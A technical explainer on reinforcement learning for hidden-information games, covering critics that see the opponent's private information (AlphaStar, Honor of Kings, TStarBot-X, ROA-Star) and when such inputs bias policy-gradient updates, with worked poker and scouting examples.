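# Value functions that see the opponent's hidden information, and the policies they train

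## Games with hidden information and the two networks that learn them

In an imperfect-information game, players act without knowing everything about the current position. Poker, Mahjong and the strategy video game StarCraft are examples. Chess and Go are not, since both players see the whole board. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) also include games in which two players move simultaneously, because neither knows what the other is about to do. Rock-paper-scissors is therefore the smallest familiar example.

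Many programs learn these games by reinforcement learning. They play, record how the game ended, and make the moves that led to good results more likely. Such a program often has two neural networks. The policy, or actor, chooses the moves, and the critic, or value function, predicts the final result from a given point in the game. The critic is used only to help train the policy, usually in a simulator that holds the complete position, including the opponent's cards. The critic can therefore receive all of this information, while the policy receives only what a player may legally see.

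### Positions a player cannot tell apart

In Fog of War chess, a player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. The full state is the arrangement of all the pieces, and the information set contains every full state that fits what the player has seen so far. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe Obscuro, a program that plays this game better than the best humans. They calculate that information sets often contain a million states and can contain a billion. A set can grow from hundreds of states to millions and shrink back to hundreds within a few moves, as pieces come into and out of view. StarCraft hides information in the same way on a much larger map, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of its StarCraft program, lists "scouting", or sending a unit to look,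 among the things a player must do.

A smaller example is a toy poker game devised by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, with a deck of three cards, King, Queen and Jack. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, and the third card stays face down. A player holding the Queen knows that the opponent has either the King or the Jack, so this information set contains two full states. In two-player Texas hold'em, before any shared cards appear, an information set contains 1,225 full states, one for each pair of cards the opponent could hold.

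Suppose the opponent in the toy game bets one more chip. The player with the Queen would like to call if the bettor has the Jack and fold if the bettor has the King. No strategy can do that, because the choice would have to depend on a fact the player lacks. In symbols, for any two full states $s$ and $s'$ in one information set and any action $a$,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s').$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it plays $a$ in state $s$. The easy way to enforce the condition is to make the policy a function of the player's history $h$, which is everything the player has observed and done. Two states with the same history then produce the same output.

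The condition fixes the probability of each move, but the move itself can still vary. A good player in these games often has to randomise, because an opponent who knows or has learned a predictable strategy can exploit it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a policy that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who plays paper.

Algorithms that ignore the condition make a characteristic error called "strategy fusion". *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) gives an example. The first player can leave and take a score of −0.6, or stay for a round of rock-paper-scissors where the second player cannot see the first player's choice. Staying is worth 0 on average. An algorithm that solves each hidden state separately lets the second player answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. It therefore calculates that staying is worth −1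 and leaves, which scores 0.6 less on average than staying.

### One update, in order

In a game that pays +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the end, training starts with the current policy playing a batch of games. The policy draws each move at random from its own probabilities. The training program logs the history, the full state and the chosen action at every turn, then records how each game ended.

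Suppose that at some turn the policy had a 30% chance of betting and a 70% chance of checking, and it bet. The critic predicted −0.2 at that turn, a slightly losing position. The policy went on to win, for a result of 1. Subtracting the prediction from the result gives 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2, which estimates the advantage, or how much better the action was than the policy's average at that point. If the policy had lost, for a result of −1, the estimate would have been −0.8.

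The last step changes the probabilities in proportion to the advantage. With a step size of 0.1 and the usual way of turning network outputs into probabilities, the win raises the chance of betting from 30% to about 33.6%, whereas a loss would have lowered it to about 27.7%. The step is small because one game is weak evidence. The training program also moves the critic's prediction of −0.2 toward the actual result.

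The rule behind the last step is the policy gradient. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, write it in a form that suits games with hidden information:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network, and $J(\theta)$ for the result the player can expect with those weights.
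- $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction in which to change the weights so that the expected result rises fastest.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over games played with the current policies, and $t$ runs over the turns on which this player moved.
- $s_t$, $h_t$ and $a_t$ are the full state, the player's history and the chosen action at turn $t$.
- $A(s_t, a_t)$ is the advantage. It equals $Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$, the expected result after taking $a_t$ minus the expected result when the policy picks as it normally would.
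- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the change in the weights that makes the chosen action more likely.

The full state appears in one factor of the formula and the player's history in the other. The formula holds exactly only if $s_t$ determines the player's own history as well as the hidden part of the game, and many common designs do not meet this requirement.

The number subtracted from the result is called a baseline. Without one, a policy that wins nine games in ten would reinforce nearly every move it makes, including blunders, and only an average over very many games would separate the good moves from the bad. A baseline removes much of that noise without changing the average update. The probabilities of all actions must sum to one, so raising some means lowering others, and a number that multiplies all of these changes equally cancels out.

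Even with a baseline, the final result carries the luck of every later move by both players. Bootstrapping cuts that noise by using the critic's prediction for the next step in place of the actual result. This gives the one-step error, the reward plus the next prediction minus the current prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

In a game that gives a reward only at the end, $r_t$ is zero until the last move, so the one-step error before then is the change in the critic's prediction. If the prediction goes from −0.2 before the bet to 0.1 after it, the error is 0.3, and the training program credits the bet with 0.3. When the critic's predictions are exact, the one-step error equals the advantage on average, but errors in the predictions carry over to the update.

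Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two approaches. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up the current and later one-step errors, shrinking each by a further factor of λ, a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

(The general version also has a discount on future rewards, which win-or-lose games usually set to 1.) Suppose the critic's forecasts in the example are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, followed by a win, which counts as 1. The errors are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. With λ = 0 the estimate is 0.3, the first error alone. With λ = 1 the intermediate forecasts cancel and the estimate is 1.2, the result minus the first forecast. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.625. At λ = 1 a poor critic adds noise but does not bias the average update, while at any smaller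 λ the critic's mistakes can bias it. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as the worse problem, because more games will average out noise, but a biased update can settle on a poor policy however many games the program plays.

### Self-play and exploitability

In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent or a past version of it, so the opposition gets harder as the agent improves. But the best strategy against that opponent also changes. In StarCraft, one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues warn in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the 2019 paper on AlphaStar, that plain self-play can cycle through such strategies indefinitely. One remedy is to play against a mixture of all earlier versions, but this takes longer because many of the games are against opponents the agent already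 beats. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, a study of a four-player card game, Patwa (2026) found that playing the current version worked better than playing saved past versions on a fixed training budget. However, Patwa tested the agents against random, greedy and rule-based players, none of which would look for weaknesses to exploit.

Exploitability measures exactly that weakness. For a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Rudolph and colleagues define it as

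$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

where $J$ is now the first player's expected result, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the agent's strategies in the two seats, and $\pi_1'$ and $\pi_2'$ are the best possible counter-strategies. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. At zero the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can do better than break even over both seats.

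Finding the best counter-strategy exactly requires working through the whole game, which is infeasible for StarCraft. Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast code to compute it exactly for five mid-sized games with millions of information sets each, then compared learning algorithms across 7,000 training runs. None of the four algorithms built on game-theoretic methods beat the plain policy-gradient methods, although many researchers had believed that the kind of update described above fails in games with hidden information unless a game-theoretic method replaces it. The plain methods did need careful tuning, including a larger than usual bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out.

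### Why the critic may see more than the policy

To choose a move in a real game, a program needs only the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$. The critic is used only during training, to supply the numbers that scale the policy's updates. Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, call it "merely a training construct". Since the critic is never used against a real opponent, it doesn't have to be restricted to the information a player can see.

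Other learning methods lack this freedom. Q-learning, for instance, learns a value for each action and plays the action with the highest value, so it needs the value function during the game, with the same inputs as in training. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) give this as their reason for choosing an actor-critic method in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*.

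The baseline argument also holds when the critic sees the opponent's hidden information. Suppose the critic's input shows that the opponent holds the King. The policy's input does not, so the action is still drawn from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)$, and the baseline term cancels across actions as before. A baseline may depend on anything except the action the player is about to take. Bootstrapping has no such general guarantee, because it uses the critic's prediction in place of the actual result.

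The simplest reason to give the critic more information is that it makes the critic's predictions easier. It is easier to predict who will win a StarCraft game when both armies are visible than when half the map is dark. Lowe and colleagues add a reason specific to games with several learners. To any one player, the rules of the game seem to change whenever the other players update their policies. For a critic that also receives the other players' actions, the rules stay the same, because it can account for what those players did.

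The design grew out of work on cooperation. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) trace the idea of training agents together and letting them act separately to planning research from 2008 and 2016. This is usually called centralized training with decentralized execution. Their method, COMA, trained teams of StarCraft units with a single critic that saw the true state of the battle, while each unit acted on its own narrow view. MADDPG, introduced by Lowe and colleagues at almost the same time, gave each agent its own critic, so agents could have opposed rewards and the method also covered competitive games. Later in 2017, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues applied the idea to robots in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, using a critic that read the simulator's exact state and a policy that worked from camera images.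 AlphaStar used a critic of this kind for full games of StarCraft II in 2019. MADDPG has since fallen out of wide use, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), but the centralized critic has spread widely. In *NashDreamer* (2026), a system that trains on games generated by its own learned model of the rules, the critic still gets both players' information and the policy gets only one player's.

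### Where hidden information can enter training

The critic, the reward and the policy itself are the three places where a designer can use privileged information, meaning information available in training but not in deployed play. The risks are different for each.

Giving the critic hidden information changes its estimate of how good a move was. The objective is still to win the game, and the policy still receives only the information a player is allowed to see. If the estimates are right on average, training moves the policy toward the same result as it would without the extra information, perhaps faster.

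Hidden information can change the objective if it enters the reward. Suppose a designer gives a StarCraft agent a small bonus whenever its army is larger than the opponent's true army, including units hidden by fog. The policy will learn whatever habits earn the bonus and keep them in deployed play, whether or not those habits win games. A bonus of $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ at each step is safe in principle, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is set to zero once the game is over. These bonuses add up, over the rest of the game, to a fixed amount that no later move can alter. Schulman and colleagues point out that when $\Phi$ is the critic's prediction, the reward plus this bonus is the one-step error. A bootstrapping critic therefore already acts as a kind of bonus, and with λ below 1 its errors reach the policy.

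Hidden information given to the policy shapes its moves directly. A designer might give the policy the opponent's cards early in training and withdraw them later, or might first train an oracle, a player that sees everything, and have the real policy imitate it, as two earlier methods that Baisero and Amato cite do. Imitation can go wrong, as it does in Kuhn's toy poker. An oracle holding the Queen calls a bet from the Jack and folds to a bet from the King. The imitator sees only the Queen and the bet, so the closest it can come to copying the oracle is to call with the probability that the bettor has the Jack. If the first player uses an equilibrium strategy that includes bluffs, the imitator calls one bet in four, while the equilibrium rate for calling with the Queen is one in three. The gap is small, but it makes bluffing with the Jack better than checking it.

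## How AlphaStar gave its critic the opponent's observations

AlphaStar used the opponent's hidden information in its critic but not in its policy or reward. DeepMind (2019) already listed "a centralised value baseline" among the parts of the network when it announced AlphaStar in January of that year. Vinyals and colleagues published the full method later that year, but they give the opponent's observations only a few sentences and one experiment, so some of the details have to come from people who summarised or rebuilt the system.

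### What the policy receives

At each step the policy receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, a map of 128 by 128 squares, and some numbers about its own economy and technology. The list leaves out enemy units hidden by the fog of war. Human players view the battlefield through a movable camera, and DeepMind gave the policy a similar one. If an enemy unit is in sight of the player's army but outside the camera's frame, the policy gets its position and owner but not, for example, its health. In a few respects the list gives more information than a human's screen. For example, it includes the armour upgrades of a visible enemy unit, which a human has to work out or remember.

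The list describes only the present moment, so the policy also has a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a running summary from one step to the next. *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019) summarises DeepMind's architecture file and reports that the LSTM has three layers of 384 units. The policy uses the LSTM's summary in place of the player's history $h_t$ to choose an action type, the units that will carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before looking again. Together these give about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step.

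The policy has one more input, a description $z$ of a strategy taken from a human game. This description lists the first 20 units and buildings the human made, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. DeepMind first trained the policy to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, and $z$ lets it keep playing the variety of strategies in those games when it later learns from games it plays itself.

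### One value function per reward

The main reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and DeepMind did not discount it. A discount multiplies a future reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step until it arrives, which makes learning easier but changes the goal. With a discount of 0.998, a reward loses half its value every 346 steps, and a win 3,000 steps away would count for about 0.0025. A StarCraft game takes thousands of steps, so even a mild discount would give the result almost no weight for most of the game.

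The result of a game alone gives little guidance about what to try. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and handles them badly, it loses more often, so it stops building them long before it could learn to use them well. DeepMind therefore added pseudo-rewards for following the strategy in $z$. One depends on the edit distance between the planned and actual build orders, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Others count the differences between the planned and actual lists of units, buildings and upgrades. Each pseudo-reward is active with a probability of 25%. A separate penalty applies whenever the policy's probabilities drift from those of the imitation policy.

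AlphaStar's critic is a set of value functions, one for each reward. One predicts who will win, for example, and another predicts how closely the player will follow its build order. The training program fits each function to its own outcomes. DeepMind gave the opponent's observations to all of them.

### Where the opponent's observations enter

The opponent's observations are the game as the opponent sees it: all of its own units, plus whatever it can see of the player's. Side by side, the two views cover nearly everything on the map. They also cost little to obtain, since the opponent in training is another program that needs those observations to play. If $o'_t$ stands for the opponent's observation, the value function is

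$$V(h_t, o'_t, z).$$

AlphaStar's critic still receives the player's own history, so its design is close to a history-state critic, which receives that history together with the full state. A state-only critic would receive the full state but no record of what the player has seen.

The whole network has 139 million weights, but it needs only 55 million of them to play. The other 84 million, about 60%, are used only in training.

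It is harder to establish which facts about the opponent enter the critic, and where in the network they enter. According to Yekun's summary, only the value functions receive the opponent's observations and a set of running scores, such as the total value of units built, the value destroyed, and the rate at which workers collect resources. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021) describes a small-scale rebuild based on DeepMind's published details. Its critic joins the output of the LSTM to both players' scalar features, which are numbers that describe a player as a whole, such as resources, upgrades and build order. The combined numbers then pass through a stack of residual blocks, which are layers that add a correction to their own input, and an arctangent keeps the final forecast within fixed limits. In this version, information about the opponent enters late in the network and only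 as scalar features, so the critic does not receive the positions of the opponent's units.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes AlphaStar's critic differently. The paper presents a StarCraft agent that Tencent trained on a much smaller budget than AlphaStar's, and contrasts the two agents' critics. It says AlphaStar runs its entire network on both players' observations and builds a matching representation of each side, which would give the critic every enemy unit and its position.

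The number of weights fits this second account better. Yekun gives a width of 256 for the residual blocks in the part of the policy that picks an action type. A two-layer block of that width has about 130,000 weights, so 84 million weights would fill more than 600 of them. A critic that only adds some totals to the policy's own memory should need far fewer. But DeepMind's diagram of the network shows "baseline features" as a separate input from the units and the map, which looks more like the account in the mini-AlphaStar paper. The difference matters to anyone copying the design, because a critic given the enemy's positions can make quite different forecasts from one given only totals, which don't show whether a large army is at home or just outside the player's base.

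### The three update rules

AlphaStar learns from games that slightly older versions of its policy played. For each agent in training, one group of machines runs 16,000 games at once and another group updates the weights. The playing machines fetch new weights every 10 seconds, and the learning machines use each stretch of play twice. By the time the learning machines use a move, the current policy may choose it with a different probability. DeepMind combined three rules to deal with this.

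The rule for the critic is TD(λ), short for temporal-difference learning. The critic's target is its current forecast plus the advantage estimate from GAE:

$$\text{target}_t = V_t + \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

In the earlier example of a first forecast of −0.2 and an eventual win, the estimate at λ = 0.5 was 0.625, so the target is −0.2 + 0.625 = 0.425. At λ = 1 the target is the result of the game, 1. DeepMind did not correct the target for games that older policies had played. Many different StarCraft commands have the same effect, such as sending a unit to either of two neighbouring points, so two policies can give commands very different probabilities and still play alike. A correction based on those probabilities would discard useful games.

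A rule called V-trace corrects the policy's updates. It multiplies each update by a ratio, the current policy's probability of the move divided by the older policy's probability, capped at 1. A move that the older policy chose 40% of the time gets half weight if the current policy would choose it 20% of the time, and full weight if the current policy would choose it 60% of the time. V-trace also multiplies credit from later steps by the ratios of all the steps in between, so ten steps at a ratio of 0.8 cut that credit to about a tenth.

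That shrinkage is severe in StarCraft because a command has many parts and its ratio is the product of their ratios. DeepMind reduced the problem by treating the action type, the delay and the remaining parts as independent and updating each separately.

The third rule, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), was new with AlphaStar. It pushes the policy toward stretches of play that went better than the critic expected:

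$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G_{t+1} & \text{if } Q_{t+1} \ge V_{t+1} \\ r_t + V_{t+1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$G_t$ is the return that UPGO credits to the move at step $t$, and the update scales with $G_t - V_t$ and the same capped ratio as V-trace. $Q_{t+1}$ is the estimated value of the next move. DeepMind estimates it as the next reward plus the critic's forecast after that move, because learning a separate value for each of $10^{26}$ actions is impractical. Until the final move, the test is therefore whether the critic's forecast did not fall over the next move. UPGO keeps following the actual game until the forecast falls, then stops and uses the forecast from just before the fall.

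Suppose the forecasts are −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the player then loses, which scores −1. The forecast rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then drops, so UPGO's return for the first move is 0.5 and the estimated advantage is 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7. Using the final result instead would give −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8. UPGO therefore rewards a good opening even when later mistakes lose the game.

This test uses forecasts based on the opponent's observations, so hidden events can change its result. For example, if the opponent begins a building out of sight that will produce invisible units, the critic's forecast drops at once, and UPGO treats the player's move at that moment as worse than average, although nothing in the player's view has changed. In a plain advantage estimate with an accurate critic, lucky and unlucky hidden events average out over many games with the same history. UPGO keeps the rises in the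 forecast and cuts off the return at the falls, so some of the credit it gives to earlier moves may be due to the opponent's hidden mistakes. The rule would be optimistic with any critic, since forecasts also move with visible luck. The published experiments do not show how much hidden information adds to this optimism.

### The experiment: 82% against 22%

Vinyals and colleagues tested the critic's extra input with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures how much worse it performs. They trained an agent to beat a fixed set of ten opponents, each equally likely to appear, instead of using the usual self-play. The opponents were the first ten Protoss "league exploiters" from the main training run. Protoss is one of StarCraft's three races, and DeepMind trained league exploiters to find strategies that the whole pool of agents could not handle. All games were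 Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction, and training ran for at most $10^{10}$ steps.

With the opponent's observations in the critic, the agent won 82% of its games on average. Without them it won 22%. That is the difference between more than four wins for every loss and more than three losses for every win. The same setup served to test the update rules, which allows a comparison:

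| Training method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| V-trace alone | 49% |
| V-trace for the policy, TD(λ) for the critic | 73% |
| The same plus UPGO | 82% |
| Critic without the opponent's observations | 22% |

Removing the opponent's observations from the critic's input caused a drop of 60 percentage points, compared with 33 for removing both TD(λ) and UPGO and training with V-trace alone. By this measure, the critic's input mattered more than the choice of update rule.

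The paper gives one percentage for each version, but not the number of training runs or the spread of results between them. Reinforcement learning results can differ a lot from run to run, which alone can't explain a gap of 60 points but does make its exact size less reliable than its direction. Vinyals and colleagues also don't say whether they retuned the training settings for the critic with less information, and settings chosen for one critic may work badly for the other.

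The experiment was also short. Its $10^{10}$ steps take a little over two days at the 50,000 steps per second that Vinyals and colleagues report for one agent. The main run lasted 44 days and about $1.9 \times 10^{11}$ steps, roughly 20 times as long. The experiment shows a large early gain, but an agent that learns more slowly could still reach the same level with enough time, so the final gain is unknown.

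The test is also unusual because the agent faced the same ten opponents it had trained against. With so few opponents, a critic that receives the opponent's build can soon identify which one it is facing, and much of its forecast may depend on that. The full league had almost 900 different players by the end, so identifying the opponent would help the critic's forecast less there, although a greater variety of hidden armies might make the extra information more valuable in other ways. Vinyals and colleagues did not run the comparison inside the league.

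The paper also doesn't measure how the critic's inputs affect exploitability. An agent that beats ten fixed opponents may have glaring weaknesses that none of them happens to attack. The 22% and 82% measure how well each agent learned to exploit others, not how easily a new opponent could exploit it. For other parts of AlphaStar, the paper does include related measures. For example, it pits whole populations of agents against each other and checks whether agents forget how to beat their own past versions.

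Finally, the experiment removed all of the opponent's observations at once, so it can't separate the value of the opponent's unit counts from that of its positions, its technology or its own view of the player. The two accounts of the architecture don't settle this either, and only an experiment that removed one kind of feature at a time would do so.

### Invisible opponent information in Honor of Kings

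Vinyals and colleagues list the critic with the opponent's observations among the parts of AlphaStar that should carry over to other games. Tencent tried it a year later in Honor of Kings, a mobile game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's home base. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits AlphaStar for the idea and calls the extra inputs "invisible opponent information". (MOBA stands for multiplayer online battle arena, the genre of the game.)

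The Tencent system has 9,227 scalar features, and 560 of them, about 6%, go only to the critic. Of those, 120 describe where the opposing heroes are, including their distances. The other 440 give the positions of computer-controlled characters and structures, such as soldiers, monsters and towers. Hidden features that are almost all about location suit the game, because the line-up of heroes is fixed before play starts and the main thing a player doesn't know is where the opposing heroes have gone. The policy has an LSTM to help it remember what it saw earlier.

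The critic has five outputs, or heads, and each predicts the future total of one group of rewards:

- Farming: gold, experience, mana (the energy that powers a hero's skills), attacks on monsters, and a small cost for standing idle.
- Kills and related events: kills, deaths, assists, bonuses for defeating the two major monsters, the final blow on an enemy soldier, and exposing an invisible enemy.
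- Damage: the hero's own health and harm to enemy heroes.
- Pushing: attacks on the enemy's towers and home base.
- Winning or losing: the destruction of the enemy's home base.

The training program fits each head to its own rewards, then combines the five forecasts into one value with a weighted sum. AlphaStar also forecasts different rewards separately, but its extra rewards are for imitating human strategies. Tencent's extra rewards are for hand-chosen signs of progress in the game, and the policy is trained to earn them as well as to win.

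Tencent's agent bootstraps its updates from value forecasts. It uses GAE with λ = 0.95 and a discount of 0.998, which together halve the weight of a one-step error every 13 steps. Most of the credit for a move comes from rewards and forecasts in the next few dozen steps, so the forecasts that use the enemy's hidden positions directly affect what the policy learns.

The paper tests the value function separately by comparing versions of it on the final agent, which can play 40 heroes. Every version gets the same training time and hardware. The baseline is the value function of OpenAI Five, a program for the similar game Dota 2. The paper reports that the invisible opponent information and the five-head design each raise the agent's Elo, a rating computed from match results. It therefore attributes a separate gain to the hidden inputs, but its text doesn't give the size of that gain or the number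 of runs. An Elo rating among related agents also doesn't measure exploitability. The finished agent won 97.7% of 642,047 public matches against top-ranked players, but that result reflects the whole system and can't show what the critic contributed.

### What later StarCraft agents kept

TStarBot-X kept the centralized critic but made it much smaller. Han and colleagues had 288 graphics processors for training, compared with DeepMind's 3,072 specialised processor cores, and they trained their agent for only one race, Zerg. Their policy has 17.5 million weights. The critic adds 2.5 million, about one thirty-third of the 84 million they attribute to AlphaStar's critic.

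AlphaStar's critic receives a summary of the opponent consisting of its general statistics, its upgrades and a count of each type of unit. In the agent's observations of its own side, those three lists contain 95 numbers. The critic also receives the opponent's $z$, a record of its build order and units so far. For the player's side, the critic reads from the policy network just before and just after the LSTM, so it also uses the player's history. If the critic's errors also adjust the layers it shares with the policy, the hidden information may influence what the policy's memory learns to keep, even though the policy never receives that information.

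Tencent's two teams gave their critics nearly opposite summaries of the opponent's hidden information. The Honor of Kings critic receives the locations of things, while the TStarBot-X critic receives what the enemy has. Both projects produced strong agents, and TStarBot-X won 14 of its 15 games against diamond- and master-ranked players. A critic evidently doesn't need a full copy of the opponent's view to train a competent player, which weakens the case that leaving out a particular kind of detail caused DeepMind's 60-point gap. However, these results don't show how much stronger either agent would have been if its critic had received the rest of the information.

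ROA-Star kept V-trace, UPGO and most of the structure of AlphaStar's league, but *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does not state what the agent's critic receives. Hidden information does enter ROA-Star's training in two other ways.

The first is a model of the opponent, trained on 120,938 recorded human games. One half of the model turns what the player has seen of the enemy into a short code. The other half predicts hidden facts from that code: how many of each unit the enemy has, which technologies it is researching, and where its key buildings stand. The recordings provide the true answers. During league training the first half stays fixed, and its code becomes an extra input to the agent. The agent can use the code in real play too, because it depends only on what the player has seen.

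Hidden information can also be used in the reward. Huang and colleagues thought AlphaStar scouted poorly and was slow to respond to the enemy's strategy, so every 30 seconds their agent earns a bonus if the model's prediction of the enemy's true strategy has improved. The training program can compute this bonus only because it has access to that strategy.

Huang and colleagues also rebuilt AlphaStar for comparison, trained it on the same hardware, and found ROA-Star considerably stronger. Based on their ablations, they attribute the gain to the opponent model, the scouting bonus and a new way of training exploiters. None of the ablations changes the critic's inputs, so DeepMind's experiment with ten fixed opponents remains the only StarCraft result in this report that measures the effect of those inputs.

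## Choosing the critic's inputs so that the learning signal stays correct

Giving the critic the opponent's observations raised AlphaStar's win rate by 60 percentage points. But some hidden inputs can push a policy in the wrong direction, even when the critic's forecasts are as accurate as its inputs allow. The learning signal is correct if its average over games that reach the same history equals the true advantage of the action. The average covers everything the player can't see, because the policy must use the same action probabilities throughout an information set.

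Most designs use one of three critics: a history critic, $V(h)$, which receives only what the policy receives; a state-only critic, $V(s)$; or a history-state critic, $V(h, s)$. The critic supplies both the baseline and the forecast used in bootstrapping, and an input that is harmless in the baseline can be harmful in the forecast.

### What a baseline may depend on

Call the extra input $x$ and the baseline $b(h, x)$. In games with a given history and a given $x$, the baseline changes the average update by

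$$-\,b(h,x)\sum_a P(a \mid h, x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

where $P(a \mid h, x)$ is the chance that the player took action $a$ in those games. If $x$ carries no information about the action beyond what the history already gives, then $P(a \mid h, x)$ is just $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$. The sum becomes $\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$, which is the gradient of a total that always equals 1, so it is zero. The baseline then has no effect on the average update, however bad its forecasts are.

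A baseline is therefore harmless if, given the history, its hidden input is independent of the action being judged. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues prove this general result in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The opponent's cards meet the condition because the policy never receives them. Mesnard and colleagues also list the opponent's private observations in StarCraft II as meeting it, provided they come from the same moment as the action. An observation logged one step late may already include the opponent's reaction.

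Later events usually fail the condition. Suppose a player bets 30% of the time and checks otherwise. Checking scores 0. The opponent folds to 60% of bets, which scores 1 for the player, and calls the rest, which scores −1. Betting is worth 0.2 on average and the position is worth 0.06, so the true advantage is +0.14 for betting and −0.06 for checking.

If the baseline's inputs also include whether the opponent folded, it forecasts 1 in games with a fold, so the bet gets no credit. In games without a fold, it forecasts about −0.15, the average over checks and called bets, so the signal is −0.85 for a called bet and +0.15 for a check. Averaged over folds and calls, the signal for betting is −0.34, so training discourages a bet that makes money. This happens because the baseline subtracts the gain from the fold, even though the bet caused the fold.

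The critic can receive some later events as input without biasing the learning signal. Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, study a program that sends each arriving job to one of two servers. They prove that a baseline that receives all the future job arrivals adds no bias, because the program's choices don't affect those arrivals. In poker, the critic could receive the order of the undealt cards for the same reason.

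Mesnard and colleagues give the example of a child who plays football with strangers and plays badly, but wins because a teammate turns out to be excellent. The child learns about the teammate's skill only during the game but didn't cause it, so the baseline may include that skill.

*Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for choosing a baseline's inputs that a designer can check on paper. The designer draws a graph of every variable in the game, with arrows from causes to effects. A baseline for an action may use any variable that cannot be reached from that action by following the arrows.

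Mesnard and colleagues also derive a correction for inputs that break the rule. It multiplies the baseline by $\pi(a \mid h) / P(a \mid h, x)$, but works only if no value of $x$ rules out an action the policy might have taken. It fails in the poker example because a fold rules out a check.

### What bootstrapping needs: a scouting example

Bootstrapping uses the critic's forecast for the next step in place of the actual result. That forecast should depend on the action just taken, so independence from the action can't be the test for the critic's inputs. Weber and colleagues set a separate, stricter condition for such forecasts. Applied to the next step, their reasoning implies that the inputs must capture every way the action affects the rest of the game. One of those ways is through what the player has learned, which the full state often leaves out.

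In a simple two-move game, the opponent secretly builds either aircraft or ground units, each half the time. On the first move, the player either scouts, which lowers the score by 0.1 and reveals the opponent's build, or does nothing. On the second move, the player picks a counter, which scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The current policy scouts half the time. The expected score on the second move is 1 after scouting, because the player always picks the right counter, and 0.5 otherwise, because the player has to guess.

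So scouting is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and not scouting is worth 0.5. The starting position is worth 0.7, so the true advantages are +0.2 for scouting and −0.2 for not scouting.

Suppose the full state consists of the opponent's build and the number of the move. At the second step it is the same whether or not the player scouted. The best forecast a state-only critic can make there is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75. The one-step signals are

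- scouting: −0.1 + 0.75 − 0.7 = −0.05
- not scouting: 0 + 0.75 − 0.7 = +0.05.

Both signals have the wrong sign. The signal for scouting includes its cost but not its benefit, which appears one move later. The scout's correct counter earns 0.25 more than the forecast, and the guesser's counter earns 0.25 less on average. GAE passes a fraction λ of those later errors back to the first move, so the signal for scouting becomes −0.05 + 0.25λ, which has the right sign only when λ exceeds 0.2.

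| Critic and setting | Signal for scouting | Signal for not scouting |
|---|---|---|
| True advantage | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| State-only, λ = 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| State-only, λ = 0.5 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| State-only, λ = 0.95 | +0.19 | −0.19 |
| State-only, λ = 1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| History-state, any λ | +0.2 | −0.2 |

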